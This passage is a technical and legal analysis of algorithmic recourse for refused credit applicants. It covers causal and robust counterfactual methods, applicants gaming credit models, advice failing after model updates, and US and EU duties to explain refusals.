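Kanamori and colleagues' paper on ordered explanations has the program choose both the changes and their order. It starts from an interaction matrix M, whose entry M_ij says how much feature j rises when feature i rises by one unit, including indirect effects. The effort needed at each step is the wanted change minus whatever earlier steps have already brought about:

effort at step k = wanted change − sum over earlier steps l of ( M from l's feature to k's feature × effort at step l )

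In the paper's loan example, working an hour longer each day adds 4 units of income but takes half a point off health. The applicant is supposed to work one hour longer, gain 4 units of income and gain 3 points of health. Two possible orders require these efforts:

| Order | Hours | Income | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, income, health | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Health, hours, income | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 |

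Income needs no separate action in either order. Kanamori and colleagues prefer to start with health because this order takes half a point less effort. But this difference comes from their assumption that a later change doesn't affect features changed earlier. If longer hours still harm health after the applicant has improved it, health ends up only 2.5 points higher. Approval in this dataset depends on income and health, so the shortfall could lead to another refusal. If all the linear effects occur, the applicant needs one extra hour of work and 3.5 points of effort on health in either order.

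The advice to deal with causes first is still useful, because working the extra hour first would spare an applicant months of seeking 4 more units of income.

The paper's objective adds the ordering cost, multiplied by a trade-off parameter γ, to an ordinary cost such as the log-percentile shift. In the program, binary variables record which feature changes at which step. This makes the program larger, by a factor equal to the number of permitted steps. With up to four steps on the FICO data and a logistic regression, the results compare as follows with a method that chose the changes first and the order afterwards:

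| | Changes first, then order | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cost | 2.21 | 1.33 |
| Total cost | 3.96 | 3.27 |
| Average time | 0.11 s | 12.3 s |

With the DACE cost, choosing both together took 277 seconds on average, close to the 300-second limit, so many of those searches probably ended without a proof that the answer was optimal. The interaction matrix came from an algorithm that infers causes from ordinary data, under the assumption that all effects are linear. The experiment measured costs with the same matrix, so it shows that the solver works, but not that people following the advice would save effort.

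### When is it right to treat changes as independent?

Wachter and colleagues defended computing counterfactuals without a causal model, partly because applicants can use them to check the lender's data for errors. Treating features as independent is correct for this purpose, because correcting a wrongly recorded salary leaves the recorded bank balance unchanged. In the salary example, if the true salary is $85,000, the corrected score is only 210,000 and the applicant is still refused. Correcting the salary would reverse the refusal only if the true figure is at least $100,000.

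The same applicant therefore needs one number to dispute the record and another to plan for a raise. The two differ, according to Karimi and colleagues' survey, because explaining a decision requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its inputs, while recommending a change also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another. The defence therefore holds for explanations but not for the advice that Wachter and colleagues also hoped to give.

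### What can a lender learn without the full causal model?

Lenders don't know the causal equations that determine how a change would affect an applicant. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) examines how much lenders can learn about these effects without knowing them.

One of the paper's examples is a lender that approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending never responds to income, a raise of 0.5 is enough. If each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the required raise is 0.5 / (1 − α). This is 1.25 when α is 0.6 and 2.5 when α is 0.8. No raise is enough when α is 1 or more. (The printed inequality has a wrong sign, but the solution is correct.)

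Estimating an average such as α is often possible, but predicting what will happen to one person is harder. Suppose a lender approves people whose value of some feature W is at least 1, and a training course raises W by 1 on average. A refused applicant who hasn't taken the course has a W of 0.5, which is 0.5 above the average without the course. The course might raise everybody's W by exactly 1, which would bring the applicant to 1.5. Or it might reverse people's positions, so that someone 0.5 above the average before the course is 0.5 below the new average afterwards. The applicant would then stay at 0.5 and be refused again. If W follows a normal distribution, both possibilities produce identical data. Even a randomised experiment can't distinguish them, because each person's W is measured either with the course or without it, but not both.

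Plečko and colleagues point out that an applicant who acts and reapplies gives the lender two observations of the same person, but some of the person's circumstances will have changed in between. In their example, a student fails an exam with a score of 0 when the pass mark is 1, and attending office hours adds 1 point. If everything else stayed the same, the student would be sure to pass. But sleep and stress also affect the score and vary between attempts. With ability fixed and sleep and stress drawn afresh, the student's chance of passing is only 50%.

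This is a serious problem for minimal changes, because the solver produces a plan that barely reaches the cut-off. The smallest change for the invented applicant puts the score only 0.014 above it, so any later bad luck, such as a car repair that raises the card balance by one point, would lead to another refusal.

The paper's main condition, "post-recourse stability", is that people's lasting traits stay the same and their changeable circumstances come from the same distribution as before. If this holds and there are no hidden common causes, a causal diagram and ordinary data are enough to find how a feature would be distributed among everyone who took a given action. They aren't enough to find how closely a person's rank afterwards would match their rank before. Plečko and colleagues describe the relationship between the two ranks with a number τ, where 1 means everyone keeps the same rank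 and 0 means the ranks are unrelated.

Because ordinary data can't determine τ, the lender has to try several values. The paper does this for refused applicants in the FICO data who had paid on time on fewer than 70% of their accounts and used more than half of their credit limit. The simulated action raised the share of accounts paid on time to 85% and lowered credit use to 20% of the limit. In the assumed diagram, both features influence the external risk estimate, so it changes too. The simulated predictions spread out as τ fell from 1 to 0.7, which makes any promise of approval less certain.

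Lenders could learn more by recording what happens to applicants who follow advice. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 people observed before and after acting, a lender could estimate τ and test the assumptions behind it. The test nearly always rejected the model when the assumptions were false. If stability fails, the lender can still learn from before-and-after records alone, but needs far more of them. The researchers simulated the before-and-after data and used their own causal diagram.

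All of this assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several features at once. For cases where one might, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that gives upper and lower bounds on an action's average effect instead of a single estimate.

### Better score or better borrower?

Ustun and colleagues warn that approval can harm an applicant who was likely to default, if carrying out the plan changed the prediction without improving their ability to repay. The borrower then has a debt they can't pay and a default on their record. In the version of the invented model that penalises past defaults, that record could leave them with no way to get another loan. The borrower and the lender both gain if the action also makes the borrower more likely to repay.

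An action that raises the score without lowering the risk of default is called gaming, and one that lowers the risk is called an improvement. The weights of a credit model don't distinguish between the two, because they measure how features are associated with repayment among past borrowers. For example, people with savings accounts may repay more often because they are careful with money, in which case opening an empty account wouldn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

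Suppose that in the invented lender's population, income and utilisation affect repayment exactly as their weights suggest, but inquiries and savings accounts are only signs of other things. The four cheapest options in the applicant's flipset then lead to these results:

| Option | Rise in score | Rise in true log-odds | Predicted chance of repayment | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation −30 points, income +$10,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
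| Utilisation −30 points, one fewer inquiry | 1.3 | 0.9 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| Utilisation −10 points, income +$15,000, one fewer inquiry | 1.3 | 0.9 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| Income +$15,000, two fewer inquiries | 1.4 | 0.6 | 81.8% | 66.8% |

The last option has the highest predicted chance of repayment but the lowest true chance. About a third of the people who followed it would default, although the model predicts that fewer than a fifth would.

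Ustun and colleagues suggest a filtered flipset. The lender would list every action that flips the decision, estimate each action's effect on repayment, and keep only those likely to turn a defaulter into a repayer. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) similarly proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. If the effects are additive, the mixed-integer program can do this in one search. It needs one more constraint, where e_j is the estimated effect of one unit of feature j on the log-odds of repayment:

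e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … ≥ required improvement

If the lender requires a true improvement of 1.286, only the first option in the table remains. An applicant whose pay is frozen then has no option, because cutting utilisation by 30 points adds only 0.9. This requirement protects people from loans they are unlikely to repay, but it also reduces the number who have recourse. It also depends on accurate estimates of the effects, which are hard to obtain from ordinary loan records.

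### How incentives change the lender's choices

Ustun and colleagues also propose using audits to measure how much gaming lowers the cost of approval. The auditor compares the lowest-cost action that uses only features with a causal effect on repayment with the lowest-cost action that may also use easily manipulated features, such as a social media profile. With the original costs, the invented applicant's lowest-cost plan uses only income and utilisation, so gaming offers no advantage. But if opening an account has a cost of 0.2 instead of 2.97, the lowest-cost plan is to open one, cut utilisation by 20 points and earn $5,000 more. The total cost falls from 1.867 to 1.333, but the true chance of repayment is 71.1%, not the predicted 80.2%. Letting applicants set their own costs can therefore steer them towards gaming, because the changes they find easiest may do the least to help them repay.

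Researchers in strategic classification look for models that still work when people manipulate their data. With a linear model, the obvious defence is a higher cut-off. Suppose applicants can hide card debt by replacing it with private loans that don't appear in the credit file, and each is willing to hide up to 25 points of utilisation. Hiding 25 points adds 0.75 to the score without lowering anyone's risk, so everyone with a true score of at least 0.636 can now reach the cut-off of 1.386. If the lender raises the cut-off to 2.136, only people with true scores of at least 1.386 can get a loan, as before.

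However, people with true scores between 1.386 and 2.136 must now hide debt to get loans they previously got honestly. Anyone in this range who has no card debt to hide, or no one to borrow from, loses access to credit. The defence works for the lender only if everyone can manipulate their data by the same amount, and even then honest applicants in this range are refused.

Companies give people this kind of information despite fears of gaming. Ustun and colleagues note that American credit bureaus offer simulators that show consumers which actions would change their scores.

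### Would a more accurate model solve the problem?

A lender might reply that applicants can game the model only because it is inaccurate, and that a more accurate one would bring the predicted and true chances of repayment together. A small example shows when this is true.

Suppose half of all borrowers are careful and repay 90% of the time, while the rest repay 60% of the time. The lender can't observe carefulness, but 80% of careful people have a savings account, compared with 20% of the others. Account holders then repay 84% of the time and people without accounts 66%. A model that predicts exactly these rates is as accurate as possible with this one feature. The lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 80%, so it tells refused applicants to open an account. For those who do, the predicted chance rises to 84%, but they still repay 66% of the time.

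More records of the same kind can't reduce this 18-percentage-point difference, because the model already predicts both groups perfectly. If everyone opens an account, the repayment rate among account holders falls to 75%. A lender that updated its model would then refuse everyone, including the people it used to approve.

Suppose the lender adds a second sign of carefulness, completion of an online budgeting course, which also doesn't affect repayment. Again, 80% of careful people and 20% of the others have completed it, and within each group completing it is unrelated to having an account. The new model is more accurate because it better separates careful people from the others. It predicts an 88.2% chance of repayment for people with both signs and 61.8% for people with neither. But someone with neither who opens an account and takes the course still has a 61.8% chance of repaying, so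 the difference between the predicted and true chances has grown to 26.5 points.

If the lender could instead observe carefulness itself, the model would be even more accurate, the savings account and the course would have no weight, and nobody would gain anything by opening the account or taking the course. The reply is therefore right when the extra accuracy comes from measuring what makes people repay, but a more accurate model can make the problem worse if the accuracy comes from additional signs that people can acquire without becoming better borrowers.

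## Will the advice still hold when the applicant applies again?

The smallest change that would get the invented applicant approved is to cut card utilisation by 30 points and earn $10,000 more, which could easily take a year. This adds 1.300 to the score, enough to close the 1.286 gap to the cut-off. But if the lender meanwhile raises its required probability from 80% to 81%, the cut-off rises to ln(0.81 / 0.19), or 1.450, and the gap to 1.350. The applicant would then be refused again despite having done everything the lender asked.

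Minimal plans barely reach the cut-off, so a change in the model can undo them as easily as bad luck can. When the changes are continuous, the applicant's new score lands exactly on the cut-off. If the model then shifts slightly, and the shift is as likely to hurt the applicant as to help, about half of these plans fail.

The advice may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model on new data or switches to another that is equally accurate. It may also fail if the applicant narrowly misses the target, or if more applicants reach the target than there are loans available.

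### New data

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one dataset and computed advice for the people it refused. They then trained a second model, with the same settings, on data from another time or place or on a corrected version of the first dataset, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. With logistic regression and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, 97% of the advice failed on bail records from 1978 and 1980, 77% on school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and 8% on German credit data and its corrected version. The second model was more accurate in all three cases, so a lender that checked only accuracy would not have detected these failures.

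Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, ran similar tests and proposed a remedy called ROAR. It repeatedly finds the small shift in the model's weights that would hurt the current plan most, then adjusts the plan to withstand it. For logistic regression, with L1 distance as the cost, they found:

| Second dataset | Integer program: cost | Still works | ROAR: cost | Still works |
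|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans, different period | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students, different school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

On the German credit data, advice from the same integer program, with the same type of model, failed for 8% of people in one paper and 47% in the other. On the bail data, Rawal and colleagues found that replacing logistic regression with another linear model, a support vector machine, cut the failure rate from 97% to 3%. These figures vary too much to suggest a typical failure rate for lenders. The tests also differ from a routine update, because the German update corrected coding errors and the small-business loans span 1989 to 2012.

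Rawal and colleagues prove that advice requiring a smaller change is more likely to fail if the boundary moves at random. When the boundary moves a distance s without tilting, as when the lender raises the cut-off, they put the failure rate at 1 − e^(−ρs), where ρ is the chance that the search stops at any given step. This formula applies to a search that overshoots the boundary by a random distance. An exact solver with continuous changes stops on the boundary, so all of its plans fail if the cut-off rises at all.

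### Missing the target

Someone who needs a $500 raise may get $505 or $499.95, as Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, point out. They add normally distributed noise to the recommended profile and calculate how often the lender would refuse the result. For a linear model, the answer is

failure rate = 1 − Φ( surplus / s ), where s = √( w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … )

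Here the surplus is the planned score minus the cut-off, σ_j is the standard deviation of the noise in feature j, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. (They use one σ for all features.) Suppose the invented applicant's income typically misses its target by $2,000 and utilisation by 5 points, in either direction. Then s is 0.17. With utilisation down by 30 points, the outcome depends on the raise:

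| Planned raise | Cost of the plan | Surplus | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.867 | 0.014 | 47% |
| $15,000 | 2.200 | 0.214 | 10% |
| $20,000 | 2.533 | 0.414 | under 1% |

In this case, an 18% increase in cost removes most of the risk. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a larger increase in their experiments. On Give Me Some Credit, with logistic regression, the integer program's advice had an average cost of 0.29 and failed 47% of the time. Their own method, PROBE, reduced failures to 24% at a cost of 0.60, and ROAR reduced them to zero at a cost of 1.74. But they added noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's full range, which is far more than the error when a raise falls a few cents short, and they added it even to features the applicant had no reason to change. With less noise, a margin would add less to the cost, but advice exactly on the boundary would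 still fail half the time.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Lenders can often choose among many models that predict repayment almost equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, and they call disagreement among its models predictive multiplicity. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites evidence that advice can fail after retraining with different random starting values or with a single record left out. A logistic regression normally has one best fit for given data and features, so starting values don't affect it, but the modeller's choice of features, bins and penalties does.

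According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), conflicts between models are more common for people who are both unlike the rest of the data and close to the decision boundary. Advice that minimises the change can put applicants in this position.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci found in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) that advice was more likely to still work after the lender changed models if it made the applicant resemble real borrowers than if it only minimised the change. Such advice also requires a larger change, though less than twice as large if the lender has a perfect statistical model of its borrowers.

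It is less clear how often good models conflict, and the most concrete figures come from criminal justice. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), models within 1% of the best one gave conflicting predictions about violent reoffending for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) replies that how much the models' predictions overlap matters more than how many competing models exist, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. This is more reassuring for applicants far from the decision boundary than for one whose surplus is 0.014.

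### More qualified applicants than loans

Advice can fail even if the weights never change. Suppose a lender can fund 40 loans and has 100 applicants. Of the 60 it refuses, 20 follow their advice and reach the cut-off exactly. Together with the 40 who already qualified, 60 people now qualify for 40 loans, so the lender raises the cut-off. The 20 who followed the advice have the lowest scores in this group, so none of them gets a loan.

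Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulates this on four real and two artificial datasets. Advising everyone to reach the old cut-off required effort from them but hardly improved their chances over doing nothing. Jabbari's method predicts the new cut-off, chooses who should receive advice, and sets each person a higher target. On census data, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who later succeeded from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting a single target for everyone did about as well with an average effort of 0.61.

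The method also helped refused men more than refused women in another test on census data. It gave advice to 84% of the refused men who could have reached the old cut-off within the effort limit, but to only 67% of the refused women who could have. Refused men's chances rose by 23 percentage points and refused women's by 11.

These results depend on a fixed approval rate. When a lender sets its cut-off to reach a target approval rate, applicants compete with each other, and each one who succeeds displaces another. But if the advice makes people better borrowers, a lender that can raise more money has good reason to approve more of them.

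### Building protection into the program

A modeller can protect a plan against changes in the weights with one constraint. Let x′ = x + a be the profile after the action. Suppose each weight w_j can move by up to δ_j in either direction, and the intercept by up to δ₀. If w_j changes by d_j, the score changes by d_j x′_j. The worst case is d_j = −δ_j when x′_j is positive and d_j = +δ_j when it is negative, and both lower the score by δ_j |x′_j|. All the weights can move the wrong way at once, so the plan survives every permitted shift exactly when

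score(x′) − δ₀ − ( δ₁|x′₁| + … + δ_d|x′_d| ) ≥ cut-off

Raising the cut-off has the same effect as lowering the intercept, so δ₀ covers both. Raising the cut-off from 80% to 81% corresponds to a δ₀ of 0.064.

The program remains a mixed-integer linear program. On a grid, the modeller knows |x_j + a_jk| for every permitted change before the solver starts. The gain from that change becomes

w_j a_jk − δ_j ( |x_j + a_jk| − |x_j| )

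and the gap grows by δ₀ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δ_d|x_d|. No new variables are needed. For continuous changes, the modeller replaces each |x′_j| with a variable t_j and requires t_j ≥ x′_j and t_j ≥ −x′_j. A larger t_j only makes the main constraint harder to satisfy, so the solver gains nothing by inflating it.

For the invented applicant, the cheapest plans are:

| What the plan must survive | Cheapest plan | Cost |
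|---|---|---|
| No change | Utilisation −30 points, income +$10,000 | 1.867 |
| Required probability of 81% | Utilisation −20 points, income +$20,000 | 2.133 |
| Every weight off by up to 5% | Utilisation −30 points, income +$20,000 | 2.533 |
| Every weight off by up to 10% | Utilisation −30 points, two fewer inquiries | 3.200 |

(In the last row, a plan with the same cut in utilisation, a $15,000 raise and one fewer inquiry has the same cost.) Protecting against 5% errors doubles the raise and increases the cost by 36%. If every weight could be off by more than 42%, no permitted action would lead to approval in the worst case and the program would be infeasible, although the applicant might still have recourse under the present model.

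The constraint also depends on where each feature has its zero. As written, an error in the weight of income counts in proportion to the applicant's whole income. If the lender first subtracted the average from every feature, the error would count only in proportion to the distance from the average. This is more realistic because refitting a model usually adjusts the intercept along with the weights. Upadhyay and colleagues scale continuous features this way.

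### Other kinds of protection

The simplest alternative is a fixed safety margin m, which requires the score to reach the cut-off plus m. For imprecise execution, the formula above gives the margin for any acceptable failure rate r:

m = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) × s

For the invented applicant and a failure rate of 5%, m is 1.645 × 0.17, or 0.28. This leads to the same plan as protecting against 5% errors in the weights. A fixed margin is easy to explain, but it is the same for every profile. The robust constraint requires a larger margin for profiles with large values, because errors in the weights change their scores more.

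Assuming that all the weights err in the worst direction together may be too pessimistic. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, consider a total change of α that the weights share. The worst case then spends all of α on the feature with the largest absolute value, so the program needs one condition per feature:

score(x′) − α |x′_j| ≥ cut-off for every feature j

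These conditions are linear too, after the same replacement of absolute values. (The paper states its result for a whole family of distance measures, but the proof works only for this one. With straight-line distance, for example, the worst shift spreads over several weights. The experiments use the version that works.)

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, instead protect against every model that fits the past data almost as well as the best one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid, which gives the condition

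score(x′) − √( 2ε x′ᵀ H⁻¹ x′ ) ≥ cut-off

ε is the permitted loss of fit, and the matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move from their best values. Without regularisation, and with fit measured as a total over all borrowers, x′ᵀH⁻¹x′ is the usual estimate of the score's variance. The score must therefore clear the cut-off by √(2ε) standard errors, which is 1.96 when ε is 1.92. This margin takes into account that the data may determine a combination of weights well even when each weight is uncertain on its own. The condition is quadratic but convex, and commercial solvers can combine such conditions with whole-number variables.

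Distributionally robust methods consider shifts in the data instead of the weights. *RoCourseNet* (2022) searches for the shift in the training data that would produce the most damaging retrained model. Each step of that search involves fitting a model, so the search doesn't reduce to one linear constraint. A lender with a linear model could approximate it by refitting on, say, 200 random resamples of past loans and adding an approval condition for each refitted model. To let a plan fail under at most ten of these models, the lender would add a binary variable for each. The problem is still a mixed-integer linear program, but the solution protects only against the kinds of variation already in the lender's data.

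### How much of the cost is necessary?

In tests by Upadhyay and colleagues, ROAR's advice cost two to four times as much as ordinary advice. Some of that cost was unnecessary. Kyaw and colleagues compared ROAR with an exact method for logistic regression on German credit and small-business loans, allowing both methods the same shared changes in the weights. They measured the "price" of advice, which is a multiple of its cost plus a penalty for a low worst-case score. ROAR's price was between 21% and 2,500% above the minimum.

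The assumed shift in the lender's model also matters. Kyaw and colleagues found that the lowest possible price of recourse was 14% to 210% higher when every weight could move by α than when the weights shared α among them. For this harsher case they used an algorithm from *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), which they describe as the first to guarantee an optimal answer. That 2024 paper also explored using forecasts of the lender's next model to lower the price, but left open how to make good forecasts.

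Neither exact method handles categories or limits on features directly. Kyaw and colleagues round the answers afterwards, which prevented them from reaching the highest levels of protection on the German credit data. The mixed-integer version includes the categories and limits from the start.

### Should the lender share the burden?

All of these methods make the applicant do more so that the lender can change its model freely. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object to this in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they found that advice more likely to survive a model update generally came with larger differences between demographic groups in the effort required. Their explanation is that robust advice pushes people towards profiles where good outcomes clearly outnumber bad ones, and these profiles mostly reflect the majority's behaviour.

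They propose that the lender train several equally good models at each update and deploy the one that preserves the most advice. If a plan survives a randomly chosen model with probability p, the chance that it survives at least one of k independent choices is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. The gain is largest for middling values of p. Ganesh and colleagues consider this desirable because an arbitrary choice of model hurts people near the boundary most, and approving someone whom almost every good model would refuse might leave them with a loan they can't repay.

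The formula applies to one applicant, but the lender must choose one model for everybody. If ten applicants each have an independent 50% chance of approval under every model, the chance that at least one of three models approves all ten is only about 0.3%. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and test a practical version, which picks from 10 or 100 models the one that keeps the most advice valid. This kept more advice valid without the extra disparity that robust advice brings, but some advice still failed. Plans that almost no model would have accepted gained little. Even so, lenders usually train many candidate models, so checking old advice against each would add little work.

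### A promise to honour the advice

A lender could also honour its advice by approving anyone who carries it out in full. Rawal and colleagues and Upadhyay and colleagues both write that a lender must be able to do this, and both credit Wachter and colleagues. Ganesh and colleagues call recourse an "implicit contract" and cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano for the view that lenders share responsibility for keeping advice valid. Rawal, Upadhyay and their colleagues study how advice fails or how to make it more robust, but they don't work out how long a lender should have to honour it.

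This is easy with a linear model, because the lender only has to store the weights and cut-off it used for the refusal. If the applicant returns within the promised period, the lender scores the new application under both the old model and the current one, and approves it if either score meets its cut-off. The applicant can therefore depart from the exact plan, for example by earning $12,000 more and cutting utilisation by 28 points, which adds 1.32 to the old score. Someone who completes the plan but picks up two new inquiries loses 0.8 and isn't protected, because the lender never said it would approve such a profile.

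The promise moves the risk of a changed model from the applicant to the lender. If the required probability rises to 81%, the lender has to accept an applicant whose estimated chance of repayment is 80.2%, which is a small concession. If every weight is wrong by 5% in the unfavourable direction, the chance is 75.7%. A lender can spread the resulting losses over thousands of loans and allow for them in its interest rates. Robust advice would instead require 36% more effort from this applicant, even if the model never changed.

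The promise has to last long enough for the applicant to carry out the plan. Three months would be too short for someone who needs a $10,000 raise, while five years could bind the lender to a model that no longer predicts repayment. A lender with limited funds would also have to set money aside for returning applicants or limit how many promises it makes. A promise also binds only the lender that makes it. Ganesh and colleagues note the same limit on their own proposal and add that robust advice has a better chance of working at other lenders, so an applicant who expects to try several may still want a margin.

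## What must lenders tell refused applicants, and do counterfactuals serve them?

In the United States, lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, people can ask how an automated system used their data to reach a decision about them. Legislators did not write either rule with counterfactual explanations in mind, but the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that a very similar kind of explanation could satisfy the EU rule.

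### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments. Its examples of reasons that would help refused consumers are a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt.

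The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it sends an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to receive them.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the lender must name factors that its system actually scored. It can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant wouldn't see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repayment. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence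 was too short.

The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns them down, the notice must give the officer's reasons. A counterfactual calculated from the score would not help this applicant, whose score was already high enough.

### Principal reasons for the invented applicant

The commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons from a credit score, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average. One uses the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the cut-off, and the other uses the average among all applicants. For a linear model,

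points lost on feature j = w_j (m_j − x_j)

where m_j is the average value of the feature in the comparison group. Suppose the invented lender has these averages:

| Feature | Applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80% | 64% | 0.48 | 45% | 1.05 |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 |
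| Savings account | No | 40% have one | 0.20 | 50% have one | 0.25 |
| Age | 30 | 37 | 0.14 | 45 | 0.30 |
| Annual income | $40,000 | $42,000 | 0.08 | $65,000 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **1.30** | | **3.00** |

In a linear model, the points lost add up to the difference between the group's average score and the applicant's. People just above the cut-off have an average score of 1.4 here, so their column adds up to 1.30, almost the same as the applicant's gap of 1.286. Comparing the applicant with these people therefore divides the gap among the features, while a counterfactual closes it with changes the applicant could make.

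The notice and the smallest change can point the applicant to different features. If the lender compares the applicant with people just above the cut-off and gives four reasons, the notice names card utilisation, inquiries, the lack of a savings account, and age. It omits income because the applicant already earns nearly as much as those people. Yet the applicant's smallest change is to cut utilisation by 30 points and earn $10,000 more. Income is included there because a raise adds a lot to the score for the effort it is assumed to take.

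An applicant who has only the notice must guess how much to change. Cutting utilisation by the full 30 points would not be enough, and neither would cutting it by 20 points and having one fewer inquiry. If they also opened a savings account, the lender would approve them, but the total change would have a size of 4.765, more than two and a half times the smallest change.

A counterfactual, by contrast, can leave out reasons for the refusal. The smallest change here doesn't involve inquiries, even though the applicant lost 0.40 points on them. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason, so this counterfactual could not replace the notice. A lender would also find it hard to argue that searching for the smallest change gives results similar to the accepted methods, because the search depends on how easy each feature is to change and the accepted methods don't. Nothing in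 the commentary prevents the lender from sending both the notice and the counterfactual.

A lender can list principal reasons even for an applicant who has no recourse. If the model had the default flag described earlier, with a weight of −3, the notice might list the past default, utilisation and inquiries. The applicant could then spend a year improving the last two without any chance of approval. With a certificate of infeasibility, the lender would know to warn them.

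### Complex models and withdrawn guidance

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave the legal argument that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too opaque to explain. In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not use the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of those reasons accurately describes the refusal.

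The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the agency's interpretation but not the duty, which comes from the act and Regulation B. The current commentary still requires accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The withdrawal changes little for lenders with linear models, since they can calculate exactly how many points an applicant lost on each feature.

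The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the rule eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons lenders give for a refusal. But the effects test had allowed claims about practices that harmed one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. An audit showing that refused women are further from approval than refused men, as Fang and colleagues found, is therefore no longer enough by itself for a claim under Regulation B.

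Some states require lenders to disclose more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show refused applicants all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the state has adopted rules that also cover those two activities. Access to all the data is better for finding mistakes than either a counterfactual or a list of four reasons, because the error may be in a feature that neither mentions.

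### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

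In December 2023 the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a case about a German credit bureau. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bureau can therefore owe people an explanation even if a lender makes the final choice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. It refused to disclose more, saying the rest was a trade secret.

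An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that the bureau should disclose her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. For a scorecard, that would mean disclosing the bins and points, which an applicant could use to run the integer program herself. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

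Paragraph 62 of the judgment matters most for counterfactuals. In it, the Court of Justice says the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is very close to the definition of a counterfactual explanation. However, the Court of Justice did not require the Vienna court to reach this conclusion, and it left room for other kinds of explanation.

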